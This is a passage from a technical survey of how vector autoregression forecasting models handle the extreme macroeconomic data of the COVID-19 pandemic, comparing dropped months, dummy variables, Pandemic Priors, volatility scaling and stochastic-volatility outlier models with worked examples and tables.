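The estimated slope also depends on when the modeller estimates it. If a fall of 4 came just before the fall of 20, as a bad March came before a terrible April, re-estimating right after the larger fall would give a slope of 130/116 = 1.12. Economists call a model with a slope above 1 explosive, because a shock grows every month instead of dying out. With a slope of 1.12, it would be nearly four times its original size after a year. Re-estimating a month later, after the rise of 15, would give a slope of −0.33.

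Extreme data can also distort a VAR's estimates of how one variable affects another. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, describe a distortion caused purely by survey dates. The US unemployment survey covers the week containing the 12th of the month, and in March 2020 the shutdowns were only just starting that week. Consumption data cover the whole month. Consumption therefore fell by 6.6% in March, while unemployment rose by less than a percentage point and jumped only in April. Weekly data show that spending and employment collapsed at about the same time. The false lag in the monthly figures would lead a VAR fitted to them to predict mass job losses a month after a fall in consumption.

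### The size of future shocks

In the slope example, the estimated variance of the shocks rises from about 0.75 to 2, which makes the forecast bands about 60% wider in every future month. If the modeller kept the correct slope of 0.5 but still assumed a constant variance, the estimated variance would be 7 and the bands would be about three times their old width. Protecting only the coefficients widens the bands further because the whole miss of 25 then counts as a shock.

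A model with stochastic volatility (SV) carries the high volatility of the extreme month forward, although it doesn't spread that month's effect over the whole sample. Carriero and colleagues estimated that the typical size of shocks to US payroll growth, measured at an annual rate, rose from below 10 at the start of 2020 to close to 60 in April. With data up to September, it was still around 20. In the spring, the SV model's uncertainty bands were usually even wider than those of a BVAR with constant volatility.

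Leaving out the extreme months makes a model's forecast bands too narrow. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated that the shocks in March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times their normal size. If the sample ends in February 2020, it contains none of these shocks, and the bands suit a calm economy. Lenza and Primiceri found that such a model's consumption forecasts were much too precise.

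### The last data point

In a one-lag AR without a constant, the forecast $h$ months ahead is $\phi^h y_t$, so an extreme latest value $y_t$ can distort the forecast even when the coefficient $\phi$ is right. If $\phi$ is correctly set at 0.5 and the latest value is −20, the forecasts for the next three months are −10, −5 and −2.5. If the next value turns out to be 15, the first forecast is 25 points too low. Carriero and colleagues use this formula to point out that excluding an outlier from the estimation of $\phi$ does not exclude it from the forecast.

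The forecast of −10 is the best available if the shock fades at the usual rate, but it is a bad forecast if the fall reverses for a reason the model leaves out, as when firms recall workers from temporary layoff. Schorfheide and Song's far too pessimistic forecasts of May 2020 show the direct effect of extreme data on forecasts almost in isolation, because the model's coefficients were estimated on data that ended before the pandemic.

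The starting point also magnifies errors in the coefficients. An estimate $\hat\phi$ that differs from the true $\phi$ changes the next forecast by

$$(\hat\phi - \phi)\, y_t$$

An error of 0.1 in the slope shifts the forecast by 0.1 points when the latest value is 1, and by 2 points when it is −20. Distorted coefficients therefore add the most error to forecasts just after the extreme data arrive. A monthly model with 12 lags uses the April 2020 value in every one-month-ahead forecast for the following year.

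### The damage in US models

Lenza and Primiceri's VAR has 13 lags and seven monthly series covering unemployment, employment, consumption and prices. The data run from December 1988 to May 2020, so 3 of the 378 months fall in the pandemic. When Lenza and Primiceri treated those months like any others, the estimated responses to a rise in unemployment became explosive, and so unreasonable that the paper omits them. When they left the three months out of the estimation, the responses looked normal again.

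The extreme data also weakened the Bayesian prior, which should prevent this kind of result. Lenza and Primiceri estimate from the data how tightly the prior holds the coefficients. With constant volatility, the model could fit the spring of 2020 only with coefficients far from their prior values, so the estimated prior became much looser. The looser prior applies to every coefficient, including those about which the pandemic contains no useful information. In the earlier shrinkage example, with a least squares estimate of 0.6 and a prior value of 1, raising the looseness $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the final estimate from 0.92 to 0.72, even though the evidence on that coefficient hasn't changed.

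Carriero and colleagues estimated their 16-variable BVAR on data up to April 2020 and forecast payroll growth in May. The table shows how such estimates affected forecasts from three versions of the model: one with constant volatility, one with SV, and one with SV and an allowance for outliers. The growth rates are monthly changes in logarithms multiplied by 12, so a fall can exceed 100%. The job figures are converted from these rates using April's payrolls of about 130 million.

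| | Payroll growth, May 2020, annual rate (%) | Change in jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | −136 | −14.0 |
| SV | −17.8 | −1.9 |
| SV with outliers | −20.1 | −2.2 |
| Outcome | +23 | +2.5 |

Employment rose by 2.5 million in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The constant-volatility forecast was wrong by about 159 percentage points, and the other two by 41 and 43.

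All three versions started from the same April data but treated volatility differently, so they gave April different weights when estimating the coefficients. This suggests that distorted coefficients caused roughly three quarters of the 159-point miss. The rest came from the starting point and from a rebound that no one could have predicted from the earlier data.

The constant-volatility model's forecasts for the next few months were between −64% and −124%. If payrolls had followed those forecasts until August, they would have fallen by a further quarter to a third from their April level. Twelve months ahead, the band that should contain the outcome 68% of the time was at least 100 percentage points wide.

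### Smaller shocks in the euro area

Pandemic data can change a model's estimates without producing absurd results. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, studied models of euro area inflation. Euro area unemployment changed little in 2020, and in their small quarterly VAR, only GDP and the euro area's share of world GDP moved in an unprecedented way.

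Adding the second quarter of 2020 to a sample that began in 1980 was enough to distort the estimates from Bobeica and Hartwig's small VAR. Shocks to GDP appeared to persist longer and to affect inflation less. Adding the third quarter changed the estimates further. In the small VAR, the responses to shocks became explosive only when the prior was weak. But in a larger VAR with 23 variables, they became explosive even with the prior that had kept the small one stable.

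A stronger prior made the larger model more stable, but the marginal likelihood, a standard criterion for choosing between Bayesian models, was higher for the explosive version, so an automatic selection procedure based on it would have picked the wrong model.

Unlike Lenza and Primiceri, Bobeica and Hartwig found that the pandemic did not change the preferred degree of shrinkage. Their main comparison covered only three settings, so it could have missed a moderate change. Their data were also quarterly and much less extreme than US unemployment data.

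To isolate the effect of the coefficients, Bobeica and Hartwig made several forecasts from the fourth quarter of 2020 with the same recent data, changing only the sample used to estimate the model. The forecasts shifted visibly, most with the weak prior.

They also estimated 40 versions of the Phillips curve by least squares, with different measures of economic slack and of inflation expectations. Including data from the first three quarters of 2020 reduced the estimated effect of slack on inflation by around 40% to 50%. In a simpler version, with only the output gap and past inflation, the slope fell by about 31%, from 0.078 to 0.054.

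As in the case above, where a fall of 20 leads to a change of zero, output collapsed while inflation excluding energy and food hardly moved. Least squares fits such a combination by flattening the slope. The new coefficients lowered the inflation forecast when slack was measured by GDP or unemployment, and raised it when slack was measured by the output gap. The average across all the versions hardly changed, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

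### After the extreme months

By 2022 the latest data were less extreme, but the coefficients could still be wrong. In *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia (2022) estimated an eight-variable monthly US VAR on data from January 1975 to March 2022, with and without separate treatment of March to August 2020, six months that make up about 1% of the sample.

Without the special treatment, the coefficients on last month's value were lower for consumption, employment and unemployment, and higher for industrial production. The treatment made almost no difference for stock prices and consumer prices. A simple correction, such as assuming that the untreated model always overstates persistence, would therefore not work.

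In March 2022 the untreated model forecast that unemployment would start to rise almost immediately, while the treated one forecast that it would first fall for about eight months. A year later, unemployment was slightly lower. The treatment also changed the estimated effects of financial shocks. After a typical rise in the excess bond premium, a measure of investors' reluctance to hold corporate debt, employment fell by 0.15% within two months in the untreated model but took about nine months to fall that far in the treated one.

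With real data, nobody knows the true coefficients, so Cascaldi-Garcia also ran a simulation. He generated 600 periods of data for four variables from a VAR with fixed coefficients. In period 501 he added shocks of 5, 10, 15 and 20 standard deviations, which faded at different rates. He then estimated the VAR with a standard Minnesota prior.

The range of estimates still included the true coefficient for the variable with the smallest shock, but the true value of 0.8 lay completely outside the range for the variable with the largest and most persistent shock. The estimates were also more uncertain than when Cascaldi-Garcia modelled the abnormal periods separately. The simulation shows how badly a standard estimate can go wrong even when the economy has not changed. It can't be used to judge whether the real economy had changed, because he kept the coefficients fixed. He also seems to have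 used a single simulated history, so the results don't show how often errors of this size would occur.

Unlike some other researchers, Sznajderska and Haug (2023) did not find serious damage in *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic*. They estimated models with 3 and 20 variables on monthly data from 1990 to November 2021. They kept the pandemic months in the sample without special treatment and still obtained credible responses to shocks. They also repeat Bobeica and Hartwig's observation that the distortion shrinks as new data arrive.

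However, new ordinary data alone would correct the distortion very slowly. In the slope example, it would take 500 more ordinary months to bring the slope from −0.5 back to zero. The longer sample probably helped mainly because it included the rebound, which Lenza and Primiceri's sample, ending in May 2020, mostly lacked. The prior and the choice of variables may have helped too. Responses can also look credible and still be wrong. In Cascaldi-Garcia's untreated estimates, employment falls after a financial shock, as expected, but much too fast.

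### Had the economy itself changed?

The slope of −0.5 is a distortion only if the true slope is still 0.5. The extreme pair fits a slope of 0.5 if the second month brought a shock of 25, but it also fits a new slope of −0.75 with no shock. To choose between these explanations, a modeller needs to know the size of that month's shock, and the only evidence of its size is the same pair of observations.

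Early tests were inconclusive. Bobeica and Hartwig's estimated Phillips curve slopes fell by almost half, but the change was not statistically significant. With data from only three quarters, that result is not evidence that the slopes were stable, and Bobeica and Hartwig thought it was too soon to say whether economic relations had changed. Slack is also hard to measure in real time, so later data revisions could change the estimated slope again.

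Lenza and Primiceri also thought it was too early to tell whether the economy had changed. When they allowed for larger shocks in the spring of 2020, their estimates were very similar to those from data ending in February. This similarity is weak evidence that the economy had not changed, because a month with shocks 70 times the normal size gets 1/4,900 of the normal weight and could hardly have altered the estimates.

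A better test needs ordinary data from after the pandemic. Stock and Watson compared 128 monthly US series before March 2020 with the same series from March 2023 to September 2024. Using a dynamic factor model with three common factors, they tested whether each series still responded to the factors as it had before. The test rejected stability for 5 series at the 5% level and for 11 at the 10% level. If nothing had changed, about 6 and 13 rejections would be expected by chance. However, the later period has only 19 months, so the test could easily miss real changes, as Stock and Watson acknowledge.

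They also checked how the two main factors, roughly employment and consumption, respond to shocks. Three of the four responses were much the same before and after the pandemic, but shocks to the consumption factor faded faster than before. The typical size of those shocks was 0.42 before the pandemic, 1.24 from March 2020 to September 2024, and 0.42 again if the later period starts in July 2021. This looks much more like a temporary rise in volatility than a structural break.

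But the pandemic recession differed from ordinary ones in its pattern as well as its size. Stock and Watson's pre-pandemic model got the direction of many changes in 2020 wrong. Spending on services usually falls less than spending on goods in a recession. In 2020, spending on services collapsed, while purchases of durable goods were 9.4% above their February level by June. To explain this, Stock and Watson added a single "COVID shock" with its own pattern of effects. It accounts for 95% of the variation in unemployment from March 2020 to December 2021 and had largely disappeared by late 2022. A modeller who kept the old coefficients and only allowed for larger shocks would still have expected the wrong industries to suffer most.

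Reichlin (2025), in *Recovering from Covid by Stock and Watson*, considers the return to normal consistent with Lenza and Primiceri's results, although, for the reason given above, those results are weak evidence for it. She also sees some signs of structural change in the labour market and asks whether the fall in labour force participation is permanent.

Stock and Watson's 128 series measure real activity, such as employment, consumption and production. They include no prices, so the tests cannot show whether inflation had begun to respond differently to the economy. Cerrato and Gitti find that the US Phillips curve became much steeper from March 2021, which suggests that it had.

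## Methods that use the known dates of the pandemic

Forecasters who re-estimated their models in the summer of 2020 knew without a statistical test which months were extreme, because the pandemic had hit the US economy in March. The obvious remedy was to give March and the next few months less weight than the rest of the sample. Forecasters have done this in four ways: they drop the months, add a dummy variable for each one, add dummies with an adjustable prior, or assume that shocks were larger in those months. These methods differ mainly in how much weight the months keep, with dropping as the limiting case in which they keep none.

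### Dropping months and adding dummies

To drop a month from a regression, the modeller deletes the observation in which that month is the outcome. In the earlier slope example, 100 ordinary pairs of growth rates gave a slope of 0.5, and one extra pair, a fall of 20 followed by a rise of 15, changed it to −0.5. Deleting the extra pair returns the slope to 0.5.

A dummy variable has the same effect. It equals 1 in one month and 0 in all others, so its coefficient $d$ matters only in that month. With a dummy for the month of the rise, the equation for the extreme pair is

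$$15 = -20\phi + d + \varepsilon$$

For any slope $\phi$, least squares can fit this month perfectly by setting $d$ to $15 + 20\phi$. The month then adds nothing to the sum of squared errors, so only the other 100 pairs determine the slope. The slope is 0.5 again, and $d$ is 25, the size of the shock. In a VAR, each dummy has a separate coefficient in each variable's equation, so dummies for six months in an eight-variable model add 48 coefficients.

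The dummy has to mark the month of the outcome in the distorting pair. A dummy for the month of the fall would leave that pair in the sample, because the fall is its predictor. For the same reason, dummies for March to August 2020 do not remove April 2020 from a model with 12 lags, because April's values are still among the predictors of every month through April 2021.

Schorfheide and Song avoid this by treating all their data for March to June 2020 as missing when they estimate the model. This includes the GDP figures for the first two quarters of 2020, which enter their model in March and June. The Kalman filter fills the gap with values inferred from the months around it.

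A modeller can also treat only some of the series as missing. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) describes a database with code that lets users discard industrial production and other real-economy series for all of 2020 and 2021, and fill them in from prices and financial data, which behaved more normally and are kept. The paper warns that treating the pandemic as a few scattered outliers could discard useful information about the economy, because the shock affected most series at once.

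Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19*, replaced the monthly dummies with indicators of the pandemic, included in the VAR as exogenous variables. When Ng added ten months of pandemic data without these indicators, the estimated responses to economic shocks became larger and changed shape. Including the indicators restored the pre-pandemic responses. An indicator is more restrictive than a set of dummies, which can fit any pattern. But a dummy for April 2020 has no bearing on later months, while an indicator can help with forecasting if the forecaster is willing to predict the course of the pandemic.

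### Pandemic Priors

An unrestricted dummy removes a month's influence completely. Cascaldi-Garcia built dummies into a Bayesian VAR in 2022 and called the method Pandemic Priors. His first version put such a loose prior on the dummies that they were practically unrestricted. Cascaldi-Garcia added a setting for the strength of the prior that November. If $g$ stands for this setting ($\phi$ in his paper), the modeller in the slope example minimises

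$$\sum_{\text{ordinary}} (y_t - \phi y_{t-1})^2 + (15 + 20\phi - d)^2 + g^2 d^2$$

The last term is a penalty for using the dummy. For any given slope, the best $d$ is $(15 + 20\phi)/(1 + g^2)$. Substituting this leaves

$$\sum_{\text{ordinary}} (y_t - \phi y_{t-1})^2 + \frac{g^2}{1+g^2}\,(15 + 20\phi)^2$$

so the extreme pair keeps a weight of $g^2/(1+g^2)$. With $g = 0$ the weight is zero, as if the modeller had dropped the pair. With a very large $g$ the weight is 1, and the method becomes an ordinary BVAR with a Minnesota prior.

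The prior can also be expressed as an assumption about the size of the shock. It gives the dummy a variance of $\sigma^2/g^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an ordinary shock. The dummy and the ordinary shock together then have a variance of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/g^2)$. For the slope, this is equivalent to assuming that the month's shock was typically $s$ times the normal size, with

$$s^2 = 1 + \frac{1}{g^2}$$

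The table gives the results for the slope example.

| Shock size $s$ | Setting $g$ | Weight of the pair | Dummy $d$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary data) | very large | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 20.7 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 24.7 | 0.49 |
| 70 | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 25.0 | 0.50 |
| infinite (dropped) | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0.50 |

Above about 20, the exact value of $s$ hardly matters for the slope.

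Cascaldi-Garcia picks the value of $g$ with the highest marginal likelihood among 18 candidates between 0.001 and 5. With eight US series from January 1975 to December 2022 and dummies for March to August 2020, that value was 0.05, which gives each of the six months a weight of about 1/400. He concludes that a modeller should discount most, but not all, of the signal from these months, and that dropping them is not necessarily optimal.

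This result is weaker evidence against dropping than it seems. As $g$ approaches zero, the prior spreads its probability over ever larger shocks, and the marginal likelihood falls towards zero whatever the data. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior allows for shocks about as large as those that occurred, so the value of 0.05 mainly measures the size of the shocks, roughly 20 times normal over the six months. This estimate is rough, because the neighbouring values he tried, 0.025 and 0.075, correspond to 40 and 13 times normal.

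His simulation gives more direct support for keeping some signal. The best $g$ was 0.075. With $g$ at 0.001, the range of estimates barely included the true coefficient of the variable with the largest and most persistent shock. But he seems to have simulated only one history, as in the first version of the paper.

Even with a weight of 1/400, the extreme pair in the slope example still counts as much as one ordinary pair, because at full weight it counts as much as 400. If the economy responded to the shock in its usual way, the extreme months contain a lot of good information about the coefficients, and dropping or heavily discounting them wastes that information.

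### Scaling the volatility of shocks

Lenza and Primiceri make the larger shocks an explicit part of the model. They multiply the shocks of an ordinary VAR by a factor $s_t$:

$$y_t = C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

The factor is 1 until February 2020. It then takes a separate value in each of the first three months of the pandemic, $\bar s_0$ in March, $\bar s_1$ in April and $\bar s_2$ in May. After May, its excess over 1 shrinks at a rate of $1 - \rho$ per month. If March is month 0, the factor in month $j$ is

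$$s_j = 1 + (\bar s_2 - 1)\,\rho^{\,j-2} \qquad \text{for } j \geq 2$$

If the factors were known, estimation would be simple. Dividing both sides of the equation by $s_t$ gives

$$\frac{y_t}{s_t} = \frac{1}{s_t}\left(C + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

which is an ordinary VAR with shocks of constant size. The modeller divides each month's outcome and predictors, including the constant, by that month's factor, and then uses any standard method. This is weighted least squares with weights of $1/s_t^2$. As Lenza and Primiceri point out, treating the pandemic months as ordinary data amounts to setting their factors to 1, and excluding them amounts to making the factors infinite.

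In practice, the modeller has to estimate the factors as well. A very large factor would make any month's errors look small after the division, so the likelihood includes a penalty of $1/s_t$ for each variable. In a model with $n$ variables and uncorrelated shocks, the best fit for a single month is

$$\hat s_t^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{e_{i,t}}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is the model's error for variable $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the normal size of that variable's shocks. The factor is thus a kind of average of how many times larger than normal the errors were. In the slope example there is only one variable, with an error of about 25 and a normal shock of about 0.87, so the estimated factor is about 29 and the slope is 0.49.

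Lenza and Primiceri use Bayesian estimation, which requires priors for the factors. For $\bar s_0$, $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ they choose a Pareto distribution under which the probability of a factor above $x$ is $1/x$. A factor above 70 therefore has a prior probability of 1 in 70, whereas a normal distribution centred near 1 would practically rule it out. The choice of prior made little difference because the data for the three months were very informative. With the estimated factors of about 17, 70 and 20 in the model, the tightness of the Minnesota prior was again close to its value for data ending in February.

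The prior for $\rho$ mattered much more. It peaks at 0.8, which means the excess volatility shrinks by 20% a month. Lenza and Primiceri's data ended in May 2020, so they contained no evidence about how fast it would shrink. With a factor of 20 in May, the model implies the following values for later months.

| $\rho$ | August 2020 | November 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
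| 0.90 | 14.9 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.95 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 11.3 |

These factors determine the width of the forecast bands and the weight of new data. With $\rho$ at 0.8, the one-month-ahead band for November 2020 is six times its normal width, and the November data get 1/36 of their normal weight. An estimate of $\rho$ that is too high therefore makes the bands too wide and slows the model's learning.

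### One factor for all variables

The factor $s_t$ applies to every variable in the model. Lenza and Primiceri call this an approximation and consider it reasonable for a period in which all variables had record changes. Cascaldi-Garcia objects that many variables did not. For example, the S&P 500 share index fell by 19% in March 2020, less than its 20% fall in October 2008.

If four of a model's eight variables have errors 40 times their normal size and the other four have normal errors, the formula above gives a factor of about 28. For the four variables with normal errors, the model then discards almost all of that month's information and makes the forecast bands far too wide.

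Cascaldi-Garcia argues that his method avoids this problem because each variable has its own dummy in each month. His estimated dummies do differ in a plausible way. Those for share prices are large only in March 2020, those for employment and unemployment stay large through August, and those for consumer prices are close to zero throughout. But he uses the same $g$ for every variable and month, so by the algebra above, each of the six months gets the same weight of 1/400 in every equation, including the one for share prices. His method therefore also has a common factor, of about 20, and the separate dummies mostly record each variable's own error. Lenza and Primiceri's model is more flexible in one respect, since it gives March, April and May different weights.

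These differences had little effect on the coefficients. Cascaldi-Garcia estimated the economy's response to a financial shock in three ways: dropping March to June 2020 from the data, scaling volatility as Lenza and Primiceri do, and using his own method. The three sets of responses were very similar, and all were quite different from those of an untreated model. One would expect this if most of the distortion came from one or two months to which all three methods give almost no weight.

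Leaving the pandemic months untreated still affected forecasts at the end of 2022. In December of that year, Cascaldi-Garcia's untreated model forecast that unemployment would rise quickly to about 4.5% by the end of 2023 and that employment would fall. With Pandemic Priors, the model forecast a slower rise to about 4% and almost no change in employment. The actual unemployment rate a year later was about 3.7%, so the treated model was closer, although it missed the continued growth in employment. A single forecast is weak evidence, however. The abstract of his February 2024 revision reports that Pandemic Priors gave more accurate forecasts than alternative methods, but he developed the method himself and the comparison covers only the few years since the pandemic, so the result needs independent confirmation.

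### The dispute over forecast bands

Researchers disagree much more about uncertainty than about coefficients. In July 2020 Schorfheide and Song reported that a VAR estimated on data up to the end of 2019 gave more stable and reasonable forecasts than one re-estimated each month. In May, when the difference was greatest, the re-estimated model's median forecast put GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40% below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20% below for the model with pre-pandemic coefficients.

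A month later, Lenza and Primiceri agreed that dropping the extreme months was acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but objected to forecasting with the resulting model because this "vastly underestimates uncertainty". Dropping the months, adding dummies and using Pandemic Priors all have this drawback, because each implies that shocks return to their normal size as soon as the chosen months end.

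As evidence, they computed what their VAR implied for consumption, employment and prices if unemployment followed the June 2020 consensus of the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters, falling to 9% by the end of 2020 and 7% by the end of 2021. When they estimated the model on data up to February 2020, the central forecasts had a similar shape to those of the scaled model, but the uncertainty bands were much narrower. The scaled model also allowed for a faster rebound in consumption.

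The scenario shows that the two approaches differ, but not which is right. Lenza and Primiceri acknowledge that the scaled model's bands for the months after May were wide because of the assumed $\rho$, and they had no outcomes to compare the bands with. Their conclusion later became more cautious. In the abstract of the published article, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), they write only that ignoring the recent data "may underestimate uncertainty".

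Schorfheide and Song tested the scaling method in their eleven-variable model, using forecasts of GDP, unemployment and inflation made in January and July 2021. They compared four ways of treating the pandemic data.

| Treatment | Central forecasts | Forecast bands |
|---|---|---|
| All data, no special treatment | Close to the SPF | Wider than when they dropped data |
| Estimation sample ends in January 2020 | Close to the SPF | Narrowest |
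| March to June 2020 dropped | Close to the SPF | Slightly wider than the narrowest |
| Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | Similar, except for GDP | Much wider than all the others |

The scaled model's GDP forecast was slightly higher than the others in January, and more accurate. In July it was slightly lower than the forecast from the sample ending in January 2020. Schorfheide and Song considered its bands unreasonably wide, especially for GDP, and attributed this to an estimated $\rho$ too high for volatility to fall fast enough. They recommended dropping March through June 2020 and using everything after that, and kept that advice in the version published in 2024.

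The untreated model's central forecasts had become reasonable by 2021, perhaps because the sample now included the rebound, but its forecast bands were still too wide.

Part of the excess width in the scaled model may come from Schorfheide and Song's version of the prior for $\rho$. Lenza and Primiceri's prior has its peak at 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while Schorfheide and Song describe theirs as having a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation. This difference raises the prior probability that $\rho$ is above 0.9 from about 12% to about 43%. The shape of the decay may also have contributed. The factor has to decline smoothly from its May value, so the model can't represent a sharp drop in June followed by a long period of slightly raised volatility. Both pairs of researchers mention that a modeller can change the number of separately estimated months.

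The outcomes do not clearly favour either side. In the second half of 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model, estimated on data up to January 2020, sometimes produced bands that were too narrow, as in the July forecast of unemployment and the December forecast of consumption. These misses support Lenza and Primiceri's warning. The case for wide bands was much weaker by the middle of 2021. Stock and Watson estimate that consumption shocks were back to their old size from July 2021, which supports Schorfheide and Song.

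Schorfheide and Song judged the width of the bands from graphs, using only a handful of outcomes. Even if a model's 90% bands are exactly right, ten independent outcomes will all fall inside them about 35% of the time. Seeing every outcome well within the bands is therefore weak evidence that the bands are too wide.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Lenza and Primiceri wrote about forecasts made in June 2020, when another shock many times the normal size was quite likely, while Schorfheide and Song wrote about forecasts made in 2021. A forecaster can also make the two decisions separately, dropping the extreme months to estimate the coefficients and then choosing the size of future shocks from the latest errors and what is known about the crisis.

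None of these treatments corrects the extreme starting point of a forecast made just after the shock.

### Choosing the months

All these methods require the forecaster to specify which months were abnormal. The pandemic had an obvious start but no obvious end. Schorfheide and Song drop data through June 2020, Cascaldi-Garcia's dummies run until August, and the euro area database has an option to discard real-economy data until the end of 2021. Lenza and Primiceri avoid a sharp end date, but their $\rho$ has the same role.

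Researchers often choose the pandemic months for convenience. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) excludes forecasts made between March and June 2020 from its comparison of accuracy after 2019, and gives simplicity as the only reason.

To find which months need special treatment, Cascaldi-Garcia places dummies on a six-month window and moves it through the whole sample. At each position, he computes the marginal likelihood once with almost unrestricted dummies ($g = 0.001$) and once with almost inactive ones ($g = 5$). If it is higher with the almost unrestricted dummies, the months in the window do. He compares the two by dividing one log marginal likelihood by the other, which works only if both logarithms are positive, so taking the difference would be safer.

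In US data since 1975, only windows starting between November 2019 and April 2020 passed this test. The evidence was strongest for the window starting in March 2020, which is why he used dummies for March to August. Windows near the recessions of 1980 and 2008 came closer to passing than most.

The result is stronger evidence about April 2020 than about the other five months. Six-month windows include April 2020 only if they start between November 2019 and April 2020. All the windows without April failed, including the one that ends in March and the one that starts in May. The test is also strict, because nearly unrestricted dummies allow for shocks a thousand times the normal size, and the marginal likelihood heavily penalizes this in every month of the window. A month with shocks ten times the normal size could therefore fail the test and still distort the coefficients.

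The check needs data from after the event, so it could not have helped much in April 2020, when nobody knew how many extreme months would follow. It is also harder to apply to a crisis that builds up gradually, as in 2008, because there is no obvious first month.

### When the old relations do not return

Cascaldi-Garcia states that his method assumes the historical relations will return after the extreme episode. The other methods depend on this assumption too, because they leave the weight of all pre-2020 data unchanged.

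Suppose that the true slope in the earlier example fell permanently from 0.5 to 0.2 in June 2020, and that shocks were back to normal by then. A modeller who drops March to June has eleven new months of data by May 2021, and estimates a slope of

$$\frac{50 + 11 \times 0.2}{100 + 11} = 0.47$$

If Lenza and Primiceri's scaling uses a factor of 20 in May 2020 and $\rho = 0.8$, the twelve months from June 2020 to May 2021 together count as only 0.7 of an ordinary month, and the estimated slope is still 0.50. The old data dominate in both cases, but the scaled model adjusts more slowly because it gives less weight to the months that contain evidence of the change. If the modeller re-estimates $\rho$ as the data come in, small errors in late 2020 should lower it and speed up the adjustment, although the estimate of $\rho$ stayed high in Schorfheide and Song's application.

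Relations between variables can also change temporarily. A dummy for a pandemic month lets each variable move in any way during that month, but the effects on later months still follow the ordinary coefficients. Stock and Watson found that the pandemic shock had its own pattern of effects, which larger ordinary shocks cannot reproduce. Using quarterly data, *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) therefore first estimates a "Covid factor", the main common pattern in the movements during 2020 and 2021 that the ordinary factors don't explain. It then applies a quarterly version of Lenza and Primiceri's scaling to allow for changes in volatility.

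The assumption of stable relations is most doubtful for inflation. Cerrato and Gitti date the steepening of the US Phillips curve to March 2021. With a factor of 20 in May 2020 and $\rho = 0.8$, the factor for March 2021 is still about 3, so that month gets about a ninth of the normal weight. All variables share the factor, so the model would discount the first signs of a change in inflation only because employment and consumption had been so volatile a year earlier.

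## Methods that find and discount extreme observations by themselves

Dummy variables for one pandemic don't help a model handle the next crisis. Some models don't need the forecaster to specify when a crisis occurred, because they estimate the size of the shocks in every month and give less weight to months with larger shocks. Most of these models build on stochastic volatility (SV), which many forecasters already used before 2020.

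### Stochastic volatility

In an SV model the shock is $\sigma_t \varepsilon_t$, and $\log \sigma_t^2$ follows a random walk whose monthly steps are normally distributed with standard deviation $\omega$. The estimation weights each month by $1/\sigma_t^2$. In the earlier slope example, where a fall of 20 is followed by a rise of 15, an estimated $\sigma_t$ of 20 times its normal value brings the slope back to 0.49 without anyone marking the month as unusual.

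SV therefore protects the coefficients well, but it forecasts volatility badly after a spike. The median forecast of the variance stays at the latest value, and the mean forecast is even higher:

$$E\,\sigma_{t+h}^2 = \sigma_t^2\, e^{h\omega^2/2}$$

With $\omega = 0.3$, the expected variance two years ahead is about three times the current variance. A crisis can also raise the estimate of $\omega$. For shocks to become 20 times larger, the log variance has to rise by $2\log 20 \approx 6$, which is 20 standard deviations if $\omega$ is 0.3, so a higher value fits the data better. With $\omega = 0.5$, the expected variance two years ahead is 20 times the current variance.

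Volatility modelled as a random walk also changes too smoothly to capture a sudden spike. The estimate tends to start rising before the extreme month and to fall only gradually afterwards, so the model gives less weight to ordinary months nearby too.

### Adding rare outliers

Carriero and colleagues keep SV for slow changes in volatility and add a second component for spikes. They call the result SVO, for stochastic volatility with outliers. The shock becomes $\sigma_t o_t \varepsilon_t$, with

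$$o_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ \text{a uniform draw between 2 and 20} & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

Each variable has its own outliers, which are independent from month to month, and its own monthly probability $p$ of having one. The prior mean of $p$ is 1/48, or one outlier every four years on average. Stock and Watson had used the same device in a model of inflation to cope with the global financial crisis.

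Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular month was an outlier. If its shock was $x$ times the size of $\sigma_t$, and $f$ is the standard normal density, the probability is

$$\frac{p\,g(x)}{p\,g(x) + (1-p)f(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{18}\int_2^{20} \frac{1}{o}\, f\!\left(\frac{x}{o}\right) do$$

The table shows the results for $p = 1/48$, taking $\sigma_t$ as known.

| Size of shock ($x$) | Probability of an outlier |
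|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

A shock of two standard deviations thus keeps nearly its full weight, while one of five loses most of it.

The outlier multiplier has no effect on later months, so volatility forecasts return to $\sigma_t$ straight after the spike. The forecasts still allow for a small chance of another outlier. With $p$ at 1%, this chance makes the forecast variance about 2.5 times as large, but it hardly changes a 68% band because the extra variance comes from rare, very large shocks.

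Carriero and colleagues estimated this model on their 16 monthly US series up to March 2021. The estimated probability of an outlier was highest for real income, at 3.2% per month, or about one outlier every two and a half years. The probability was about 1.1% for payrolls and 0.3% for housing starts.

### Adding fat tails

Some series have many moderately large shocks that are too small to count as outliers and too frequent for a normal distribution. The SVO-t model therefore adds another multiplier, $q_t$, which usually stays near 1:

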